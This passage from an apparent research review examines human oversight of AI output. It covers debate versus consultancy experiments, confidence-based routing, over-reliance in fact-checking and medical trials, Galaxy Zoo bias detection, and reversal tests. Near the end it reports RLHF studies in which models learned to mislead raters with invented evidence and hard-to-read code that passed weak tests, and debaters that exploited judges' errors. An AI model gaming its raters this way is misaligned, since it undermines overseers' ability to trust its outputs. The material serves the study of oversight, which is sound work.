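Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 58% and 50%. The researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few to show that AI answers held good researchers back. But the results suggest that some engaged non-experts can do much better than a model that is right 75% of the time, and that a company could find them with a test that includes unaided research.

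In the final version, Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with "open consultancy", where a frontier model chooses its own answer and argues for it. They also stress that their own methods were simple and that the results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as multi-turn debates.

### Debate before a human judge

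In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several turns, and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose if an equally capable opponent was looking for its flaws. In the ibuprofen case, one system might argue that the answer is safe and the other that it leaves out a dangerous interaction with warfarin. The rater would then only need to check whether the interaction is real, without having to think of it first.

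Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues used this comparison in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024. The debaters had read a QuALITY story, while the judge saw only short quotations from it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in both studies were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and that many errors in Michael's human consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so were less accurate.

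The experts in these studies could pass on their advantage easily, because a single quotation can settle what happened in a story. A pharmacist's advantage is understanding, which is harder to convey in a quotation. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how researchers at New York University tried to test debate across a gap in understanding by asking people who couldn't program to judge code. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. Judges could question the debaters or the consultant and search the web.

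Five judges took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. They were right in eight debates in each pilot, and in ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine in the second. The difference between 16 out of 20 for debate and 19 out of 20 for consultancy could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.34). The team dropped the project because the judges were almost never fooled, rather than because debate scored lower. Non-programmers who face a capable, dishonest expert should often be fooled, so the experiment hadn't created the problem that debate is meant to solve.

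The models were bad at arguing for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo defended one by appealing to the program's "abstract" logic, and in another debate said that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. With harder programs, the honest side made mistakes too. Some judges also worked through the code themselves instead of relying on the debate. Judges searched the web only once or twice per session on average, and often badly, for instance by searching for a variable name that meant nothing outside that program.

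### Debates about facts people get wrong

Two more recent experiments chose judges partly for what they already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, with help from either two copies of GPT-4o in a debate or one acting as a consultant, all able to cite scientific sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Mainstream judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate, in 8.6% of cases compared with 22.9% for consultancy.

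The comparison depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing a model to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen can make consultancy artificially weak. Rahman's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges ended up with the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held for a consultant that chose its own answers, and it was right a share a of the time, judges would score

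0.84a + 0.37(1 − a).

Consultancy's accuracy passes debate's 70.1% once the consultant is right about 70% of the time. Consultancy with a reasonably good model could therefore have beaten debate in this study, and so could simply accepting that model's answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and recruited 507 people from Prolific across several experiments. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants held a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3%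 to 57.6% with debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final score is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives the final score a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than chance. Because they started below 50%, judges who dropped their first answer and guessed at random would also have improved, by about nine of the 16 points. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having specialists verify them.

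Commercial models that chose between the statements without reading a debate were right 84–93% of the time. The comparison with people who read a debate is loose, because the researchers had selected many of them for being wrong, but the gap is very large. A rater who copied one of those models would almost certainly have scored higher than one who read the debate.

Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than having the judges talk to each other. When the researchers grouped verdicts and weighted them by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussion among the judges after a debate left accuracy essentially unchanged. Confidence also predicted accuracy, as judges who were at least 75% sure were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the pooled sample. A company could accept those confident verdicts and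 send the rest to a specialist, but about a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would be wrong.

Replacing human judges with AI doesn't reliably fix this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but several other models showed no clear gain, and one small model got much worse. Elasky and Nakasako report that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks, apparently with models as judges. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible.

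Supporters of debate can fairly reply that deference is a good strategy only with a model that gives its best answer. A model that had learned to mislead its raters would be most persuasive where it was wrong, and a consultant that is wrong half the time only roughly simulates such a model. With a misleading model, debate's record of protecting right answers matters more than its overall accuracy. But the debaters in these experiments had not trained against the judges they faced. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debaters did train against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

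## Choosing the form of AI help and measuring over-reliance

Debates and lists of things to look up give raters more to read on every question. A company can also choose which questions its raters get and how much of the AI's work they see with each one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested both choices on ordinary rating work, in which non-experts checked whether sentences by Google's chatbot Gemini were true.

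### Sending people what the AI is unsure about

The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The team built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rater split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the team discarded the badly formatted attempts. The team took the most common verdict as the rater's answer, and the share of usable attempts that agreed with it as the rater's confidence. If 30 of 40 usable attempts produced "accurate", the answer was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.75.

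The human raters came from Prolific. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. In the first wave, 475 of them researched the sentences online without AI help. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which still leaves the AI ahead.)

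The AI did much worse when its attempts disagreed with each other. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638. The raters got about 30 more of the 280 right than the AI did, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%. The gain is small, but people had to judge only 15% of the sentences.

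The gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 after seeing which thresholds worked best on these sentences. Routing also can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 that no person would have checked. Even flawless human raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. In the ibuprofen case, an AI rater that confidently approved the dangerous answer would never send it to a person.

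Three other raters with training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate. But as with any consensus labels, some of the Prolific raters' lead on the 280 could come from making the same mistakes as the people who set the labels.

### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

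In the second wave, the team gave raters AI help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. An AI that is less accurate than the rater can still help, because it may have found the right web page even when it reaches the wrong verdict. The raters worked in ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Some saw only search results, and some also saw the quotations the AI had selected. Others saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence, in various combinations. One group saw a "debate", a pair of full write-ups supporting opposite verdicts.

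Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% for single raters. The debate group did worst, at 64.9%. It had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

The 69.3% figure for the unaided group comes from the paper's chart. The appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the paper's other figures better, so the gain was probably about six points, not four. The evidence for that gain is weaker than p = 0.023 suggests, because the study tested nine forms of help. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be nearly one in five.

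### Measuring over-reliance

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether raters followed the AI when it was wrong. To find out, the organiser splits the items by whether the AI was right, then compares raters with and without AI help in each group.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
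| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, since the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences.)

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but when it was wrong, raters over-relied on it and did about 16 points worse than people with no help. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that fell just short of significance. The debate and the plain search results made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong, perhaps because raters ignored them.

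The overall effect of a form of help is

a × G + (1 − a) × H,

where a is the AI's accuracy, G is the change in raters' accuracy when the AI is right, and H is the change when it is wrong. For quotations this gives 0.605 × 8.0 + 0.395 × 2.5 ≈ 5.8 points. For the display with reasoning and a verdict it gives 0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 ≈ 2.4 points.

If raters reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, quotations would raise overall accuracy by about 7.5 points, and the display with the verdict would raise it by 11.6. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the display with the verdict, even though it makes raters worse at catching the AI's mistakes than they would be alone. This error becomes easier to make as the AI gets more accurate.

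The unaided group is essential because people also make some of the AI's mistakes on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that 13 Spanish family physicians held with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant ran in every consultation, but the physicians could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 points of the 55.8%, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). One of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker. A company can copy the design by recording the AI's verdict on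 every item and showing it to a random half of the raters.

A company measuring over-reliance will need many items on which the AI is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one from 61.5% to 45%, each group has to make about 140 judgments on such items. For a five-point drop, each group has to make about 1,500. The statistically insignificant result for quotations therefore doesn't prove that they are harmless. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it takes 2,800 ordinary items to produce 140 mistakes, so most companies will have to create some wrong advice on purpose.

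### When raters improve

The study's best result, 91.3%, came from a further round in which raters saw the quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the study kept the AI's verdicts for the rest. But that round had no unassisted raters. The comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first wave, and raters from earlier rounds could return, so some had more practice.

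A third wave included an unaided group. Individual raters in this group scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the uncertain sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. When the team again combined majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Much of the earlier rise to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice.

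It isn't clear how much the raters learned, because weaker ones may have dropped out and some had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Still, a company might gain as much from keeping its raters as from designing a better display. It should also repeat the test whenever its raters improve or it changes the AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro is long out of date, and there are probably fewer sentences that people would judge better than a current model.

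### Whether specialists resist wrong advice

Trials with physicians suggest that specialists follow a good deal of wrong advice, though a pharmacist should still be harder to mislead about warfarin than a rater who has never heard of the drug.

One of these trials, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other half scored 84.9%. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice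 the overall gap. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

This trial had no unaided group, so it can't separate over-reliance from missing out on good advice. Physicians given a flawed suggestion may have done no worse than they would have alone. But there is some evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

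Experience offers some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

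Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured reliance without a separate unaided group. Their 46 dermatology physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations and could change their own. This produces two rates:

- Where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time (110 of 171 cases).
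- Where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (31 of 48 cases).

A perfect judge would score 100% on both. Someone who copied every AI answer would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, so the physicians were using some judgment. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied all its answers.

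Physicians were much easier to mislead when they found the AI's citations convincing. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. This is a reason not to assume that quotations are a safe form of help. However, Chanda's physicians saw the sources together with the AI's answer, whereas the DeepMind raters saw quotations without a verdict, which may have made the quotations easier to read critically. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because physicians already persuaded by the AI may judge its sources more favorably.

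An AI's reasoning misled the DeepMind raters when it came with a verdict, but it helped radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive no help, GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while the other two formats made no significant difference. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25–31% of the time if they saw it alone and 30% of the time if they saw it with reasoning. When the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, they gave it 63–80% of the time.

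Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave only an answer. When it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was right on 65%. On cases where its answers were equally good in all three formats, reasoning brought no significant benefit. Radiologists can also use their training to check reasoning about a scan, while non-experts often can't tell whether a plausible argument about drugs is sound. So a company might reasonably show its pharmacist the AI's reasoning and its non-experts only the quotations, but it should test this first.

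Specialists may also have less to gain from help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from AI models significantly helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased AI answers greatly reduced the gains. None of these trials gave lay raters and specialists the same wrong advice on the same items, so they don't show how much safer a specialist would be than an engaged non-expert.

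### Earlier evidence on people working with AI

Physicians who do better with AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, fit a pattern already found in many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed neither a significant loss nor a significant gain on this second comparison.

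The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the analysis, for example, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help they scored 69% on the reviews, which was below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was above both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Routing by confidence takes advantage of this by finding the items on which people still outperform the AI.

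*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team as the 2024 analysis, covers generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results included AI alone. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, and crowdworkers benefited less than other participants. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. These are all correlations across very different experiments. Only small samples of the agents' work were checked, and errors in it could have affected the results.

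OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code, was an early attempt to give working raters this kind of help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested it on code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs and described each one. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

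OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also used code with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Contractors who started from the comments of CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did, often because they deleted its comments. According to OpenAI, reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, and the company began to add similar critics to its rating process.

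In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this gap is useful, because CriticGPT had picked out suspicious answers for review. Some could be over-reliance, since these answers had no planted bugs to check the critiques against.

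### Judging first, warnings and planted errors

Raters can't copy advice they haven't seen, so a company could make them record a verdict before showing them the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this order with 70 American physicians. Those who judged each case before seeing the AI's opinion scored 82% after seeing it, and those who could see it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% that the physicians who judged first had scored before seeing the AI's opinion. The group that could see it from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

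So judging first did not improve accuracy, but the trial didn't compare the groups on cases where the AI was wrong, which is where it ought to help. Chanda's physicians also judged first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. Judging first also had a side effect in Everett's trial, where physicians pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently, but it appears from the transcripts to have leaned towards what the physician had written. A company that asks raters to judge first should therefore obtain the AI's verdict without showing it the raters' answers.

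Even if a first verdict doesn't change the final one, it records what the rater would have said unaided. The company can use these records to calculate Chanda's two rates during ordinary work. Collecting a first verdict takes extra time on every item, so the company might ask for one on only a random sample.

Warnings alone don't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. The DeepMind raters read in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, but they still over-relied on its verdicts. The team also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong from about 61% to 67%, but it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The Pakistani physicians also followed wrong suggestions, despite 20 hours of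 training. Neither study included a group without the warnings or training, so these may still have reduced over-reliance somewhat.

A company can measure over-reliance directly by planting wrong advice. It can attach a wrong AI verdict to some test items and hide that verdict from a random half of the raters. The errors should resemble the AI's real ones, which is difficult. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs their contractors inserted differed from the mistakes models make naturally. The company should also plant errors from the first day, since a run of correct suggestions, like the one the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw, may lead raters to stop checking.

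Too many planted errors would lead raters to trust the AI too little. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the company plants wrong advice on a tenth of the items, the advice raters see is right only 85.5% of the time. Raters who learn from that advice will overturn more of the AI's good answers than they should. None of these studies tested whether planted errors also make people more careful, so for now the reason to use them is to measure over-reliance.

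### Overseers who redo the AI's work

Some overseers rely on the AI too little and redo its work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, October 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with experience grading in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

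Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. "You still had to read everything," one complained. Another knew the job was to oversee the AI but slipped back into grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam.

Redoing the work can be useful. It is the same as judging first, and it gives the company an independent verdict to compare with the AI's. But it saves no labour, and nobody can do it properly in 15 seconds, so a company that wants independent verdicts should ask for them on fewer items and allow enough time. If it wants people to look for likely errors instead, it has to tell them where to look, because some participants, when left to choose, suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade.

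The participants then designed interfaces to keep themselves on task. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it leads people to grade every answer. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Others added reminders to stop after a certain time, or put borderline fails in a separate area so that no student would fail because of an AI error. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong marks the participants found, so we don't know whether these designs would help them find more.

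One participant also wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about. Like DeepMind's routing rule, this would leave errors in the AI's confident verdicts unchecked, so an overseer should also check a random sample of those verdicts. In the DeepMind study, a random sample of 100 confident verdicts would have contained about eight errors.

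## Finding errors that all raters share

Checking a random sample of verdicts finds only the errors that the checker can recognise. A shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, such as approving the ibuprofen answer. It limits how accurate a majority vote can be, and measures of agreement don't reveal it. Galaxy Zoo volunteers made a shared error in 2007, and the astronomers who ran the project measured it without knowing the right answer for any galaxy.

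### The galaxies that seemed to turn anticlockwise

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers sorted galaxies with six buttons, including one for clockwise spirals and one for anticlockwise spirals. The direction depends on which side of the galaxy we see, so about half should appear to turn each way. But Land, Slosar and colleagues reported in *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) that 85,276 people had cast 2.27 million votes for clockwise and 2.48 million for anticlockwise.

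Each galaxy had about 39 votes, and votes on the same galaxy are not independent evidence about the sky, so the team converted the vote totals into the equivalent of 58,632 clockwise and 64,049 anticlockwise galaxies, a difference of 5,417. If each galaxy were equally likely to turn either way, the standard deviation of that difference would be √122,681, or about 350. The excess was over 15 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Either the universe had a preferred direction, contrary to a basic assumption of cosmology, or the volunteers were biased towards choosing anticlockwise.

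Requiring more agreement among volunteers did not remove the excess. Among galaxies on which more than 80% of volunteers agreed, 51.9% were classified as anticlockwise, and among those with more than 95% agreement, 53.5% were. The team also tried giving more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the majority, but this made no significant difference. Such weights can't correct a shared error, as the Dawid-Skene example showed. A few careless people could not explain the excess either, because volunteers in general clicked the anticlockwise button more often.

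The team then put mirrored pictures on the site. Mirroring reverses the direction a galaxy appears to turn, so if the excess had been real, volunteers should now have chosen clockwise more often. The table gives each button's average share of the votes.

| Pictures | Clockwise | Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mirrored | 5.5% | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| Mirrored | 5.6% | 5.9% | 51.2% |
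| Mirrored, if the excess had been real | 6.0% | 5.5% | 47.8% |

These figures are enough to separate the volunteers' preference from the sky. Let t be the true share of anticlockwise spirals and b the amount that the volunteers' preference adds to it. The unmirrored pictures give t + b = 0.522, and the mirrored ones give (1 − t) + b = 0.512. So

b = (0.522 + 0.512 − 1) / 2 = 0.017 and t = 0.5 + (0.522 − 0.512) / 2 = 0.505.

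The volunteers' preference accounts for 1.7 percentage points, and the remaining half a point is small enough to be chance.

The preference also affected which galaxies passed the 80% threshold. In a random sample, 839 clockwise and 923 anticlockwise galaxies passed in the original pictures, and 864 and 905 passed in the mirrored ones. When Land and colleagues required each galaxy to pass in both versions, 739 of each were left. The exact tie is partly luck, since even a perfectly balanced sky would produce one only about one time in 50. The rule removed 16% of the galaxies that had passed in the original pictures.

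Volunteers' habits had changed since the original votes, perhaps because a publicity drive had brought in new people, and they now clicked "star or don't know" more often. For a fair comparison, the team therefore needed unmirrored pictures on the site at the same time as the mirrored ones. According to *In the eye of the beholder?*, a post on the Galaxy Zoo blog, a miscommunication had left the ordinary pictures out, but the site was also showing black-and-white versions, which the team used instead. In a comment below the post, one volunteer described clicking through to a magnified picture, which wasn't mirrored, and classifying the galaxy by that. If many people had done this, their votes would have stayed the same even if the excess had been real.

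Nobody has established why the volunteers preferred anticlockwise. In the comments, one team member was "pretty sure" that the site's layout explained it, because the anticlockwise button was in the middle. Another doubted this because an earlier study by a different researcher had also found an excess. A company can measure a bias without knowing its cause, though knowing the cause would help in removing it.

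### An error in choosing what to judge

Volunteers almost never mistook a clockwise galaxy for an anticlockwise one. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, studied the votes on 458,012 galaxies large enough to show spiral arms. When some volunteers chose a direction and others disagreed, the others nearly always said that the galaxy was elliptical or seen edge-on. Volunteers were slightly more likely to recognise a faint spiral as a spiral if it turned anticlockwise.

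Hayes and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the volunteers' judgments with software one step at a time. They first replaced the judgments of direction. When they mirrored 29,250 pictures, the software's result reversed in all but five, so it had almost no bias toward either direction. But an excess of two to three standard deviations remained as long as volunteers decided which galaxies were spirals. The researchers then trained a second program to pick out spirals from features unrelated to direction, such as colour. When that program chose the galaxies, the excess disappeared, even when volunteers judged the direction.

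A company can have the same problem if non-experts decide which chatbot answers go to a pharmacist. Suppose they recognise medical advice in formal language but often overlook it in casual conversation. The pharmacist could then judge every referred answer correctly but never see many of the casual ones. Checking the pharmacist's verdicts wouldn't reveal the missed answers, so the company also has to test how the non-experts select them for review.

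### Reversal tests for AI output

The astronomers' method also works on chatbot answers. The company changes something that should either reverse the right verdict or leave it unchanged, then checks whether the raters' verdicts change or stay the same as they should.

| Change | What should happen | Likely cause if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | Raters prefer the same answer as before | Preference for a position |
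| Make an answer longer without adding any claims | Its accuracy rating stays the same | Preference for length |
| Make the tone warmer without changing the content | Its accuracy rating stays the same | Preference for a friendly manner |
| Replace a claim with its opposite | Approval turns into rejection, or the reverse | Raters can't judge the claim |

The calculation for swapped answers is the same as for mirrored galaxies. If 58% of raters prefer answer A when it comes first and 50% prefer it when it comes second, coming first adds (58 − 50) / 2 = 4 percentage points. Without that effect, 54% would prefer A, which is the average of the two figures. A company that shows every pair in both orders equally often therefore cancels the position bias without having to measure it. Swapping the order doesn't cancel a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

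Changing an answer's tone can also change its meaning. "Ibuprofen may be safe with warfarin" makes a weaker claim than "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin", so raters may have good reason to score the two differently, apart from their tendency to prefer confident wording. Adding a friendly greeting or a compliment tests the effect of tone more cleanly because neither changes the medical content.

Opposite claims can reveal errors even when nobody at the company knows the answer. Suppose one group of raters reads that two drugs are safe together and another group reads that they are not. If 70% of the first group and 55% of the second approve what they read, many of them must be wrong. Whichever claim is true, the average error rate is at least

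(1 − |0.70 − 0.55|) / 2 = 42.5%.

But if every rater approves the false claim and rejects the true one, this minimum is zero. The test can detect guessing, but not a false belief that all the raters share.

The company should run both versions at the same time and assign raters to them at random, because raters' habits can change within months, as those of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers did. It should also avoid showing one person both versions close together, because the rater will probably notice and try to be consistent. Even then, a reversal test only finds biases that somebody thought to test for, and changing the order, length or tone won't reveal that raters don't know about warfarin.

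### What happens when a model trains on shared errors

Careless mistakes do limited harm in training, as long as they don't favour one kind of answer. Suppose attentive raters choose the better of two answers 90% of the time. The usual reward model will then score it ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 points higher than the other. If a third of the raters instead click at random, the better answer gets only 77% of the votes but still leads by 1.2 points. But if 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer because it sounds better, that answer leads by 0.4 points, and training will push the model towards it.

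Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this effect in small models that are long out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

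The researchers trained the story model once on people's ratings of similar arguments and once on votes from the public site Arena. They had no large set of ratings for programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which imitated the students' own checks.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
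|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. In one example, its program passed the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

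The raters mostly shared these errors. Depending on the task and the reward, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The raters' verdicts on programs also correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. If they had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two raters would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Much of their agreement came from something other than the truth, probably the simple tests that most of them relied on. A company with an answer key for some items can make the same comparison.

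Time pressure presumably made the raters easier to fool, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled raters would have done better. But when they instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

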